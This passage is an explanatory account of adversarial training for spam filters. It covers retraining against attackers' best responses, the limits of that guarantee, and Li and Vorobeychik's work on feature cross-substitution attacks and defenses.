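4. Retrain the filter and repeat from step 2 until the attacker produces nothing new.

In the example, the first round might add a copy of the advertisement with the same four good words. Retraining would make those words less useful, so the next attack would use others. Lowd and Meek's experiment did not let the attacker get a new list of good words after each retraining. In Li and Vorobeychik's experiments, the process usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. Li and Vorobeychik argue that adding altered messages and retraining only once gives little protection.

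When the process stops, the training data already contains, for every spam message, the attacker's best response to the final filter. The filter's total training loss includes the loss on all these responses, so its loss under attack can't be higher than its training loss. Unlike the adjusted naive Bayes filter, this filter is also penalized for letting unaltered spam through, because the original messages are in the training data too.

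This guarantee covers only the training messages, and it requires the defender to find the attacker's best response. That is easy for a linear filter if every change counts equally against the attacker's budget, but for many other filters and ways of counting changes, the defender must use a search that may miss the best attack. The loss can also be high even when the bound holds. If the attacker can insert hundreds of words, the filter may have to ignore almost all good words to keep spam out, and it would then probably lose accuracy much as a filter with no negative weights does.

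Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* shows that reducing the number of features can make a filter easier to evade when attackers can swap similar ones. Suppose a designer keeps "pills" in the vocabulary but drops "tablets" to save space. The spammer can then replace "pills" with "tablets", which removes a word the filter penalizes without adding another. A filter that keeps both words can give both a positive weight, so that either counts as evidence of spam.

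To include such attacks in training, they group features that can replace each other. In one test on the Enron emails, they treated words as equivalent if they differed by up to two, three or four letters. These substitutions sharply raised error rates under attack, and larger groups raised them further, for naive Bayes, two kinds of SVM and a neural network. Letter differences are only a rough guide to meaning, since two words that differ by two letters may have unrelated meanings.

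Li and Vorobeychik report that, against an attacker with a limited budget, their mixed-integer method clearly outperformed an ordinary SVM and an SVM with an L-infinity penalty, and that RAD did nearly as well. RAD doesn't appear to have hurt performance much on unaltered mail, although the messages it adds make spam count for more in training.

Both methods still need a model of the attacker. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge this. They tested RAD against attackers that differed from the one used in training and found it considerably robust to several such mismatches. This answers the objection better than Dalvi and colleagues could, but a designer can only test attackers that someone has thought to describe. If the modeled attacker can replace letters and add up to 20 words, the guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who adds a 400-word invisible story.
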